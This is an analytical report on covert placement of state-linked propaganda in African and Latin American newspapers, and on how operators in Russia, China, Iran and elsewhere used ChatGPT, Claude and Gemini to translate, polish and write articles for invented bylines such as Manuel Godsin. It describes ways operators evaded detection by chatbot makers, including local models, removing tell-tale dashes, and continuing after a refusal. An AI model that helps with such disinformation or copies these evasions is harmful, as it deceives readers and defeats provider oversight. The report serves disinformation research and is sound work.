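Africa Confidential's *Propaganda swamps social media but Moscow fails to sway the juntas* (2026) tested some of the Company's largest political claims and found them "false or wildly exaggerated".

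- Staff wrote that the Company's specialists had drafted Mali's new mining code. Africa Confidential credits Mamou Touré, a Malian mining expert who wrote the main changes in 2022, and notes that Mali neither nationalised the mines nor favoured Russian firms.
- Staff wrote that their campaign had led Niger to cancel the French company Orano's licence for a uranium mine. The president whom the army overthrew in 2023 had already been considering it.
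- They also claimed a part in creating the alliance of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Analysts told Africa Confidential that the three governments formed it themselves, in response to pressure from the regional bloc Ecowas.

Staff had reason to exaggerate even in papers meant only for internal use, because they would want to impress the superiors who held the budget, though Africa Confidential seems to find the exaggeration striking. Maxime Audinet, a specialist in Russian politics, told France 24 that the important question was whom the documents were for, and that they contain no qualitative measure of success.

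The lists of articles deserve more trust than the political claims, because a superior in Moscow could open a link but couldn't easily find out who had really drafted a Malian law. The prices fall in between, because checking them would have meant asking the outlet, which would have exposed the operation. An employee who wanted to steal could do it most safely by buying a real article and overstating what it had cost.

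Audinet warned against taking all the figures at face value because of the "endemic and intrinsic corruption" in Russia's propaganda system. One anonymous source told Forbidden Stories that in December 2025 people in the Foreign Intelligence Service discussed an audit to trace some of the spending. No journalist has shown that any particular employee stole anything, but the account suggests that the Company's funders had doubts about where the money went.

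### How many articles ran?

The Argentine and French-language West African lists together contain about 900 articles over five months, or about 180 a month. The August list has 516 items, well above that monthly average, because it also includes videos and social media posts and covers other countries.

The lists contain errors in both directions. Some articles appear more than once in the Company's spreadsheets, which inflates the total. Several smaller Argentine outlets appear to have copied pieces that were already online. An employee of El Ciudadano had "no idea" why the outlet was on the list, denied receiving any money and thought it might have republished the articles from other sites. A middleman may have promised the Company extra copies as part of a package, or the Company's staff may have searched for copies afterwards and entered them as purchases. Readers of El Ciudadano could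 still find the articles, so they count as published even if nobody there sold anything.

Staff could also have missed copies that nobody told them about, which would make the lists too short. According to Africa Confidential, some publishers deleted articles after journalists told them where the money had come from, so a count of live pages today will be lower than one made in 2024.

Nobody appears to have published a cleaned count of the published articles. Where staff recorded a link to each article, researchers with the spreadsheets could open the links or their archived copies, remove duplicates and mark which outlets ran an article first and which only copied it. That would give a fairly reliable count, though it wouldn't show how much anyone was paid.

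## Where has generative AI been found in placed articles?

The Company's spreadsheets list the price of each article but not how it was written, and readers can seldom tell from the finished page. The firmest evidence about AI comes from the companies that run the chatbots. When OpenAI suspects an account, its investigators can read the user's prompts and ChatGPT's replies, then search the web for the same words. A close match shows that someone used ChatGPT in producing a particular article. Outside researchers can expose an invented author, but they usually can't tell whether AI helped with the writing.

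### Sponsored Discontent

In February 2025 OpenAI gave the name "Sponsored Discontent" to the operation behind the Spanish-language articles about American homelessness and fentanyl. The ChatGPT users involved wrote their prompts in Chinese and worked mostly during mainland Chinese office hours.

The users produced short comments and images attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School, and also prepared newspaper articles. Accounts posing as Americans and Indians posted the comments and images on X, where few people reacted. The posts resembled the work of Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, and OpenAI says it might have treated the whole case as Spamouflage if the same users hadn't also been preparing the articles.

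The users chose Chinese articles and had ChatGPT translate and lengthen them, and someone dealt with the outlets. The work peaked before November 2024, when Peru hosted the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific governments. The articles followed American news, including politicians' false claims about Hurricane Helene, Donald Trump's tariff policy and a hotel workers' strike. They criticised both main parties and treated each problem as a sign that the country or its leaders had failed.

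OpenAI lists 19 published articles that match what the users generated. It doesn't discuss who owns the outlets, though ownership greatly affects how to interpret the list. La República, Wapa, El Popular and Líbero all belong to Grupo La República, a publisher in Lima, and Ecuador's Expreso and Extra are sister papers.

| Publisher | Articles in each title | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Grupo La República, Peru | La República 6, Wapa 3, El Popular 3, Líbero 2 | 14 |
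| El Universal, Mexico | El Universal 2 | 2 |
| Gráficos Nacionales, Ecuador | Expreso 1, Extra 1 | 2 |
| El Plural, Spain | El Plural 1 | 1 |

Four publishers therefore ran the 19 articles, and a single advertising contract could explain all 14 in Peru. The two in Líbero fit that explanation best, because Líbero is a sports daily and the articles were about masculinity and the honesty of election speeches.

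The evidence of payment is also consistent with one seller. The users asked ChatGPT to translate references to Spanish-language receipts from a Latin American news organisation, which OpenAI doesn't name. Fourteen separate editorial decisions is probably the least likely explanation, but shared ownership doesn't prove there was one deal, because each title may have sold its own space. OpenAI reports a "sponsored" label on only one article, in Wapa. If one payment covered the whole group, its titles probably ran other paid articles without the label.

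Almost all the outlets credited the same person, and some described that person as the legal representative of Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, which OpenAI believes is a Chinese company. OpenAI offers no evidence that a government paid the company. The main evidence of a link to the Chinese state is the attacks on Cai Xia. The link is a reasonable inference, since a culture company would have little reason of its own to publish essays in Peru about American hotel strikes, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the match between the articles and ChatGPT's output.

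According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*, Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and investigates misuse for OpenAI, told reporters that the company couldn't have connected the posts on X with the articles without seeing how the users worked with its software. Using ChatGPT made the articles quicker to produce, but unlike hiring a translator, it also left a record at an American company, which exposed the operation.

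### Manuel Godsin

A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described a Russian operation it called "No Bell", a pun on an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

Meta had found the network first. It removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages and shared what it knew with OpenAI, according to ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command. Some of the pages posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. A page called "Kenya Watchtower" was originally named "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably acquired it from someone else.

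OpenAI traced part of the network's output to one ChatGPT account, which probably originated in Russia. The user normally wrote in English but sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian from a manager, including corrections and detailed comments on drafts. The user also used Google's Gemini to make images.

African news sites published the long articles, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin. His biography listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, a master's degree in international crisis management from the University of Oslo and a post at the International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies. OpenAI found no trace of him in Bergen's library or Norway's national research database. The University of Oslo told Code for Africa, whose investigation Vanguard republished, that it offers no such degree and has no record of a student with that name. An organisation with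 the centre's name appears to exist in Sudan, but its email address doesn't work, and its web domain dates only from 2025, after Godsin had begun publishing. His portrait matched a photograph of a St Petersburg law student on a Russian legal networking site.

OpenAI counted 53 articles under his byline, apparently using Muck Rack, a website that collects journalists' published work. Code for Africa confirmed 42 of them and found that outlets had published these 77 times, on at least 27 websites in eight African countries. ADF, citing the same investigation, gives 38 articles and 73 publications, four fewer of each. Code for Africa may have revised its list by four articles that each ran once. The version in Vanguard includes a reply that arrived after first publication, so 42 and 77 are probably the revised figures.

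Of the 77 publications, 45 were on platforms associated with Independent Media, the South African group that had earlier used the fake journalist Jamie Roz. As in Peru, one publisher accounts for most of the total. Some of the other sites weren't fooled either. Investigators had already flagged 13 of the 27 sites in work on foreign manipulation, and nine of those are actively pro-Russian, so their editors may not have cared whether Godsin existed.

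Independent Media's position is harder to judge. The Sunday Independent, one of its papers, didn't answer Code for Africa's questions. The group has also run columns by Edmund Phiri, whom the news site News24 and DFRLab investigated and judged to be a persona. South Africa's Press Council ordered the group to remove one of the columns and apologise for it. The cases of Phiri, a suspected persona, and Roz, a proven fake, make bad luck an unlikely explanation for the group's publishing Godsin, but they don't show that anyone there knew he was Russian.

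How the articles reached most outlets is unknown. The clearest clue comes from The South African, a news site that tagged its Godsin article as partner content but ran it under the byline of its own campaign manager. After the investigation appeared, the site took the article down and promised tighter control over "paid content". The article therefore seems to have been an advertisement, and the Company's accounts list another, in Argentina's Realpolitik.

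Code for Africa also compared Godsin's articles with those of African Initiative, a Moscow-based news agency funded by the Russian state. In September 2024 African Initiative accused Bancroft, a US-linked private military company, of destabilising the Central African Republic. Within days, Independent Media's website IOL and the Sunday Independent ran a Godsin article with a similar argument. In March 2025 an article in African Times about South Africa's ambassador to Washington followed an African Initiative story by two days. Some of the ideas may have come from African Initiative, but the close timing is only modest evidence because commentators often write about the week's news.

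Code for Africa puts more weight on a Godsin article about Crisis Action, a British NGO that he accused of stirring up protests in South Africa. The article appeared on IOL on 18 September 2025, and the Strategic Culture Foundation, a Russian site under American sanctions, published the same text two weeks later. The investigators call this the "smoking gun" for outside amplification. It shows that a Russian outlet amplified the article, but not who produced it, since any website can copy a text. The Russian instructions from the user's manager are better evidence of who produced the articles.

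None of this shows how many of Godsin's articles AI wrote. OpenAI says that many of the long articles from this account carried his byline, but that doesn't mean most of his articles came from the account. OpenAI sometimes distinguishes between the two groups, describing three articles about the German arms company Rheinmetall, for example, as either generated by the operation or published under Godsin's name. It also gives no date for the account's first article, so a person may have written some of Godsin's early articles without AI. Vanguard calls him an "AI 'expert'" in a headline, but the documented parts of his identity are an invented CV and a photograph of someone else, neither of which requires AI.

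### The Orania story

The best-documented spread of a Godsin article began on 25 September 2025, when the Sunday Independent and the Sunday Tribune, in print and online, and IOL published his claim that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in the Northern Cape, after cutting aid to South Africa. According to the article, residents had received Starlink satellite terminals from "a powerful donor", and social media posts showed the kits in boxes with the seal of the US First Lady's office. Godsin then asked whether recent events formed a pattern of deliberate foreign pressure on South Africa.

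MSN, Microsoft's news portal, also ran it. MSN takes articles from other publishers through a partner programme and had published at least nine of Godsin's, all from Independent Media. Microsoft's rules for the portal restrict hoaxes and propaganda, but MSN's editors would have had to question a large South African newspaper group to apply them here. MSN has since removed two of the nine.

On 3 October the Sunday Independent retracted the article "fully and unreservedly" and said it had removed the story from all its platforms, including social media. The retraction named only the Sunday Independent, so readers of the Sunday Tribune might never have learned that the story was withdrawn.

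By then other people were repeating it. The African Diaspora News Channel, which has nearly two million YouTube subscribers, posted a video whose title stated the secret aid as fact, and someone shared the video on Nairaland, a Nigerian forum with 3.3 million members. Code for Africa argues that publication in the mainstream press gives a story an authority that survives a retraction. That is plausible, because a YouTube presenter can cite a Sunday newspaper without mentioning an analyst nobody has met. But the subscriber and member figures don't show how many people watched the video, and Vanguard doesn't give that number. It doesn't date the video either, so the channel may have posted it in good faith before the retraction.

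OpenAI doesn't discuss the Orania article, so the Godsin story with the clearest record of spreading may have been produced without ChatGPT.

### Trolling Stone

The same February 2026 report describes an operation in Argentina with no obvious state backer. Argentine authorities had arrested Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian, as the alleged leader of a cult. The operation defended him, attacked the Argentine legal system and harassed the local edition of Rolling Stone, which had called him an "extravagant guru".

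A user in Pakistan, whom OpenAI connects to a for-hire business, wrote in English, while others, probably in Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan, mostly wrote in Russian. The user in Pakistan had received written orders, which included 20 posts a day from each fake account and a daily progress report, and asked ChatGPT for help carrying them out.

The operation used ChatGPT to write short general news items for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, all registered on 14 and 15 October 2025. It also used ChatGPT to translate articles about the Rudnev case from Russian into Argentine Spanish, and to write comments that fake readers posted under those articles. Most of the translations appeared on the operation's own pages, but Argentine news websites published a few.

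On 26 October, a Russian-speaking user used ChatGPT to edit an article that claimed to refute Rolling Stone's reporting. Several news sites published it the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. Fake accounts then cited it in comments on the magazine's Facebook posts, including posts about music. The article gave these accounts a link to what looked like independent reporting, although most of their posts drew hardly any response.

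OpenAI identified the news-site articles by matching their text to ChatGPT's output, but it couldn't establish how the articles had reached the sites or why the sites had accepted them. Facebook's transparency settings showed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI doesn't name a client, but Rudnev's supporters are the obvious suspects, because some of the Russian-speaking users also asked for help with promotional messages for women's groups about yoga and shamanism, subjects that press reports connect with recruitment into his alleged cult.

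Russian speakers prepared these articles, apparently to help one man in a criminal case. Without a state client, this isn't foreign content placement, but it is a useful warning for investigators. If an Argentine editor had kept the Word file of one of the articles and found Cyrillic in it, almost anyone would have blamed Moscow, because the Company had recorded about 250 paid articles in the country the year before.

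### Cases since March 2026

The largest new case is the Iranian operation that OpenAI calls "Bogus Bylines", which included the Ervin B. Hoskins column in Florida. Its articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Publication sped up in March 2026, after the war began.

Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the seven invented names, Michael Harrison, had already appeared that March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign on its platforms. The operation kept placing articles for about seven more months. Removing the accounts linked to the persona evidently didn't warn the editors receiving the articles.

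The operators used ChatGPT to polish drafts and write the pitches. It isn't clear who or what wrote the drafts. The operators also used it to write social media comments in English and Persian, and reports on their own work.

The almost 100 articles include republished copies and contributions to Daily Kos, an American political site. According to Mina, Daily Kos pointed out that the contributions had appeared on its community platform, where users can post without the review before publication that staff writers get. They count as published articles, but no editor had to be deceived into accepting them. Other placements probably mattered more, since one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. Still, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

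Johnson also quotes OpenAI's view that the activity looked like "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign". If so, the operators were contractors and their client remains unidentified, as in the West African cases. After the Florida column was discovered, PeaceVoice, which had supplied it, tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. The larger problem was that the author was invented, and the new rules would catch a real contributor's AI-written article more easily than a carefully edited one from an invented contributor.

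"Dark Clark", the Russian operation in the same announcement, used AI far less to write articles. Its front was the Social Research Center, the sham Latin American think tank, which claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora and had an invented leader called Mia Clark. The center's unwitting local staff did most of the research. According to NPR, the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

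Some of the fakes spread widely. One recording had Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, had a water company employee warning that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off supplies to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. Fact-checks and official denials like this led OpenAI to put the operation in category 5 of the Breakout Scale. It put the Iranian operation in category 4.

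Those ratings describe quite different things. In the Iranian case editors published the operators' own text, while in the Russian case journalists and officials responded to fabrications, sometimes only to call them false. The Russian operators also told their superiors that a member of the European Parliament had responded to them. That claim deserves the same suspicion as the Company's boasts about Mali. The similarity may not be a coincidence, since Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw signs of a connection to the Company, also known as Politology or La Compania, though it didn't attribute the operation to any specific group.

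Operators don't always try to place articles in the press. The International Burke Institute, another Russian think tank, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, published academic work under the wrong authors' names and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that gave Russia the highest military score. ChatGPT accounts promoted it on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* describes no attempt to place articles in newspapers, and the largest Telegram followings it mentions were between 10,000 and 20,000.

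Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its own findings on Iranian operations in September 2026. In one operation, an operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist, told it to imitate his writing, and used the results to talk with people who thought they were talking to him. According to Mina, other operators used Claude to hide which institutions were behind political material or to identify the owners of anonymous accounts. None of the cases Mina describes involves a placed newspaper article, though hiding an institution's role is a large part of covert placement.

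### What the chatbot companies can't see

OpenAI can monitor only the use of its own software, and some of its users also use other companies' software. The No Bell user tried Gemini. Users in another Chinese operation, exposed in February 2025 alongside Sponsored Discontent, referred to DeepSeek and a version of Meta's Llama, which people can run on their own computers. Axios notes that this kind of local use is harder to detect because no company is monitoring it. Nimmo said the operators might have wanted to make their activity harder to trace, but that other explanations were possible.

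A case in the February 2026 report shows that an AI company may see only a small part of a covert campaign. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan one against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The status reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own equipment. OpenAI learned about this only through the user's editing requests.

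The known cases therefore cover only operators who used an American chatbot carelessly enough for its maker to notice, so they can't show what share of placed articles involves AI. Graphika counted ghost reporters and fake experts between 2021 and 2026, but the published articles don't reveal how many of their operators used AI. Users in both No Bell and Trolling Stone also tried to make ChatGPT's text look less machine-written, which makes it harder to tell from the articles alone.

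OpenAI's evidence is also difficult to check from outside. Code for Africa could confirm that Godsin was invented, but it had to rely on OpenAI for the claim that ChatGPT wrote his articles, because only OpenAI holds the account's records. The company has some interest in how these stories come out, since catching propagandists makes it look vigilant and it may prefer to present its product as a minor convenience to them. Antoniuk quotes its conclusion that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI easing some of the work. The details of the cases support that conclusion quite well, but OpenAI selected them.

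OpenAI published the headlines of all 19 matching articles for Sponsored Discontent, so anyone can look them up and see who ran them. A similar list for No Bell would be easy to publish and would show how many of Godsin's articles came from ChatGPT, when the first one did, and whether the Orania article was among them.

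## Does AI widen the channel or only make it cheaper to fill?

Even a full list of the Manuel Godsin articles that ChatGPT wrote wouldn't show whether ChatGPT increased the number that newspapers published, because the Russian operators could have hired a writer instead. AI adds articles only where writing limits how many an operator can place, and that depends on what else the operator has to pay for.

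### The cost of a placed article

An operator pays for up to five things, in money or staff time.

| Cost | What it buys | What AI does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | An article of the right length and tone | Removes most of it |
| Translation | Fluent French, Spanish or English | Removes most of it |
| Persona | A name, biography, portrait and perhaps some profiles | Helps a little |
| Middleman | Someone editors will answer, who can pass on money | Hardly changes it |
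| Outlet's fee | The space | Doesn't change it |

Inventing an author was already easy before AI, as the stolen and stock photographs used for the personas Dongobada and Anita Pettit show. Giving a persona a record of published articles takes longer, because editors have to publish them. The middleman's job is even harder to automate. Software can write the message to an editor, but Aubin Koutele got a reply because he was a working journalist, and he could send money afterwards.

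The Company recorded an average cost of $631 per placement in its Ivorian campaign. This example assumes that the $631 covers only the outlet and any middleman, in proportions nobody outside the operation knows, and that a person would charge another $60 to write and translate the article. The $60 is a guess, set a little above the €45 that Ephrem Yalike first earned for each article in Bangui. If AI does that work for free, the total falls from $691 to $631, a saving of 8.7%. If the $631 already included the writing and translation, the saving is 9.5%.

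The share of the cost that AI saves is w / (w + f), where w is the cost of writing and translation and f is the cost of everything AI doesn't change. The table applies this formula to other prices in the Company's accounts, as reported by Peruchon and Layan and Álvarez Jurado.

| Placement | f | w | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest in French-speaking West Africa | $250 | $60 | 19% |
| Ivorian average | $631 | $60 | 9% |
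| Argentine average | $1,120 | $60 | 5% |
| The article on Libya | $10,000 | $60 | 0.6% |
| Unpaid opinion piece | $0 | $60 | Nearly all |

A specialist writer and a good translator might cost $200 instead of $60, which would raise the Ivorian saving to 24%, but the operator would still have to pay the other $631. If they cost $60, a fixed budget buys about 10% more articles than before.

An unpaid opinion piece requires no fee and usually no middleman, but editors reject many of them. If one submission in ten succeeds (an assumption) and the operator writes a new piece each time, human writing costs $600 per published piece, about as much as buying a placement in Ivory Coast. If AI cuts the labor for each attempt to $5, a published piece costs $50. The $600 is probably too high, because an operator can send a rejected article to another paper. But each paper has its own rules on length and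 style, and AI is also good at adapting texts to them. The Iranian operators behind the Hoskins column used ChatGPT to do this.

If these estimates are roughly right, AI will probably change unpaid placement a lot but have little effect on paid placement. Operators will probably send out more free articles, including to papers that would never sell an unmarked column. Those with money are likely to keep paying wherever editors sell space.

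Paying operators have mostly behaved this way. In August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release, the Company's staff recorded an average price of about $660 an item. The Chinese users in Sponsored Discontent wrote with ChatGPT and apparently still paid for placement, so it saved them more time than money.

The Russian network Rybar also seems to have expected to pay for publication. Rybar is a pro-war military blog co-founded by a former defence ministry press officer, according to The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa*. In an operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food" in February 2026, a user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. The list included paid publications in French-language media, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, and a network of accounts to spread the results. The most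 ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the plans, so they may never have got beyond a sales pitch. But the pitch still offered paid publication in the press, even though the people making it could already generate as much French text as they liked.

Some editors also seem to care less about the quality of writing than one might expect. The Russian user in No Bell had a ChatGPT article placed on a Ghanaian news site after somebody removed its dashes to hide where it came from. This garbled a sentence, but the site ran the article anyway.

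AI also changes the editor's calculation. In the earlier example of a small Central African paper, a free article saved reporting time worth 6,000 CFA francs and carried an expected loss of 2,000 francs from possible embarrassment, leaving the editor 4,000 francs ahead. An editor with a chatbot can fill the same space for almost nothing, so a stranger's free article saves very little and still carries the risk. A 50,000-franc fee is as attractive as ever. AI therefore makes free articles cheaper to send but less worth accepting where the editor only wants filler. It matters less for opinion pages, where editors want a named outsider with something to say, as Hoskins seemed to be.

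### One site before and after AI

The best measurement of what AI does to a propagandist's output comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Researchers had already downloaded a nearly complete record of its posts. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023, a period in which its operators switched to AI.

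DC Weekly switched to AI-written stories on 20 September. Until then it had copied every story from a few other sites, mainly the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state network RT, sometimes replacing the source's name with its own. After the switch the wording was new, and searching the web for a sentence found no match. The facts, quotations and pictures still matched an article that another site had published the same day. One of the first new stories ended with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

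Other leftover notes show what the operators had asked for. One described an article as critical of American support for Ukraine and cynical about NATO. Others contained scores, with reasons but no stated maximum, such as 75 for a Fox News story about abuses at the US tax agency. The operators were apparently using the model to help choose stories as well as rewrite them.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after it switched to AI. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as the baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. They couldn't rule out that something else inside the operation had changed at the same time.

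Copying an article costs even less than having AI rewrite it, so the increase can't have come from saving on writers. More likely, the operators had run short of suitable articles to steal, because only a few English-language sites published the slant they wanted. With AI, they could add that slant themselves to an ordinary Fox News report or a Russian state media story that needed translating.

To measure the range of subjects, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article belonging to topic i. An article about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as the article spreads across more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with every other number of topics they tried. This shows that the typical article mixed more topics. It doesn't show that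 the site covered a more diverse set of subjects, as Wack and colleagues conclude, because a site could publish on a hundred subjects, one per article, and still score close to zero.

Their other test gives better evidence that the articles' subjects changed. In it, a language model rated how well statements such as "The text mentions guns" described articles from June and October.

| Subject | June 2023 | October 2023 |
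|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas's 7 October attack on Israel could account for some of this, but coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They accept that the new mix of subjects may have been an unintended side effect of using AI.

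To test persuasion, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. The 880 people in the analysis rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. People who read articles from either period agreed with the claims substantially more than people who hadn't read the articles. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers rated the site about equally credible in both cases.

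This is a fairly demanding comparison for AI, because professional propagandists and partisan writers wrote the older articles. It is also narrow, since the readers were American and all 20 articles concerned one war. Not finding a difference doesn't prove that there was none.

The operators also owned DC Weekly, so the study can't show whether AI helps get an article past an editor. The same network spread stories through media in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt, but Wack and colleagues didn't measure that. DC Weekly was useful to its owners for just over a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, and the filler served as a backdrop for them. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Publishing 2.4 times as much filler may have made the site look more like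 a newspaper, but nobody has shown that it made the yacht story spread further.

### Cheap text before and without ChatGPT

Propagandists were producing text in bulk before chatbots, and not only under the names of ghost reporters. Ebene Media TV, the Cameroonian site with 37,918 articles, began posting actively in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, according to DFRLab. It averaged around 50 articles a day up to April 2024, more than half of DC Weekly's average of about 94. Some of the later articles could have involved AI, but the business had evidently set out to publish in bulk before ChatGPT was available.

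Some operators still prefer copying articles to generating them with AI. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators checked 36 articles dating from September 2025 to May 2026 from the International Burke Institute, the Russia-linked think tank, and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The institute credited Yunas Samad's article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, published by Cambridge University Press, to a professor at Nottingham. It ran a Migration Policy Institute paper under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

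OpenAI found that ChatGPT had written posts promoting the institute but none of the articles on its site. This doesn't rule out other companies' software, but some of the text reads like older machine translation of a Slavic draft. One article calls Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

Copying suited the institute because it wanted to look scholarly and could take existing scholarship. But copying also left evidence, since anyone who searches for a stolen paragraph can find the original. DC Weekly's AI rewrites produced no such match. For an operator who fears exposure, avoiding such matches may be a better reason to use AI than saving money on writing.

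Fish Food gives the clearest evidence on reach. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI.

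Six tweets are a small sample, and differences in wording could have had some effect even within one batch, but the gap is so large that wording is unlikely to explain much of it. A newspaper's readership is the nearest equivalent to an account's followers, and writing another article doesn't enlarge it. OpenAI's ratings of the two Russian operations also depended on where their material appeared. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, yet Fish Food stayed in category 3 of the Breakout Scale because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick up its material. No Bell reached the low end of category 4 because newspapers ran its articles, although its largest known Facebook page had only some 3,000 followers.

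### Do fake outlets replace placement?

An operator who can fill a website cheaply might stop bothering with editors. Russia has tried this in Africa on a considerable scale. EEAS's *African initiative* (2025) records that on 12 June 2025 Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, published a joint report with the British foreign ministry and the European Union's diplomatic service. The report covered African Initiative, the Moscow news agency whose stories resembled some of Godsin's, and a covert network of sites that included Newstop Africa. Viginum thought a web marketing company had probably run the network as African Initiative's subcontractor.

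According to *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*, an AFP report in Bukedde, the covert sites carried several thousand articles, mostly about subjects such as cinema, sport and music. Viginum believed the operators hoped other media would link to the sites. Dozens of automated accounts also posted links on blogs. Few people read any of it, and the sites seemed to have been inactive since December 2024.

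African Initiative, the openly Russian agency, didn't do much better with its website. It had published over 18,000 articles by April 2025, but the site averaged only 35,000 visits a month that winter, according to Ojeme, in *Nigeria targeted in digital Russian influence campaign, says French intelligence report*. That is about two visits a month per article. The agency had more success on Telegram, with 70,000 subscribers across its channels. It also runs journalism schools and press trips, much as China does, according to Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *The African Initiative*. These efforts to win over other outlets' reporters suggest that it isn't satisfied with publishing on its own site.

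Newstop's operators continued after December. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes them in 2025 feeding long Russian texts into ChatGPT, asking for a short video script, and having it translated into French with a description and hashtags. For more elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for prompts that another company's software could turn into pictures. An artificial newsreader presented some of the videos.

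This was efficient, but few people followed the brand. Newstop Africa's X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The newsreader's YouTube and TikTok channels had about 1,900 followers each. One video reached 63,300 views and another 87. OpenAI saw no sign that other people had shared them or that the press had cited them.

OpenAI had put this operation in category 3 because Newstop's sister sites seemed to have "information partnerships" with websites in Britain. Viginum and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material to the websites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating to category 2. The operators had a supply of AI text and their own news brand, but they still wanted to appear on other people's sites.

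Stories from fake outlets sometimes reach the real press. In early February 2026 La Dépêche africaine, an outlet with about 10,000 followers on X, falsely reported that Burkina Faso had sold a power plant to Russia. It used a report from the state broadcaster RTB and altered the presenter's voice. Several observers shared the story in good faith, according to allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*, and a man quoted in the article says journalists sometimes pick up such inventions. The network works against the Sahel's military governments, so Russia is unlikely to be behind it. The story spread because it was startling and seemed to come from a national broadcaster, not because the site published a lot.

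African Initiative may have supplied ideas for some of Godsin's newspaper articles in a similar way. An article on a fake site can also give a ghost reporter something to cite. In these cases the cheap site supports a newspaper placement but doesn't replace it. Usually such a site achieves very little.

### AI inside the newsroom

Editors have the same software too. *Journalism in the AI era* (Radcliffe, 2025) reports the results of a survey that the Thomson Reuters Foundation ran in late 2024 among journalists it had trained. The survey received 221 complete responses from more than 70 countries in the Global South and other emerging economies.

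| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI in their journalism | 81.7% |
| Of users, use it for translation | 51.8% |
| Of users, use it for fact-checking | 37.6% |
| Of users, taught themselves | 57.6% |
| Have an official AI policy at work | 13% |
| Say their employer bans or opposes AI | 5.3% |

The respondents had all taken the foundation's courses and chose to answer a survey about AI, so the first figure is probably higher than it would have been for African or Latin American journalists in general. This also makes the lack of policies more worrying, because the employers of less well-connected journalists are unlikely to be better organised. AI use has very likely grown since, though Radcliffe's figures can't show how quickly newsrooms have adopted rules for it.

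Heavy use of AI without rules could unintentionally hide the origin of wire copy. Suppose a radio journalist pastes a French Xinhua story into a chatbot and asks for a one-minute bulletin in Lingala. The credit usually sits in the byline or in brackets beside the text, so the bulletin can easily leave it out. Listeners then can't tell where the story came from, as readers of the French original could, and a researcher searching for Xinhua's wording won't find the bulletin. If the station had signed terms like the Brazilian Senate's, which required the full text and a credit, it would have broken both requirements without noticing.

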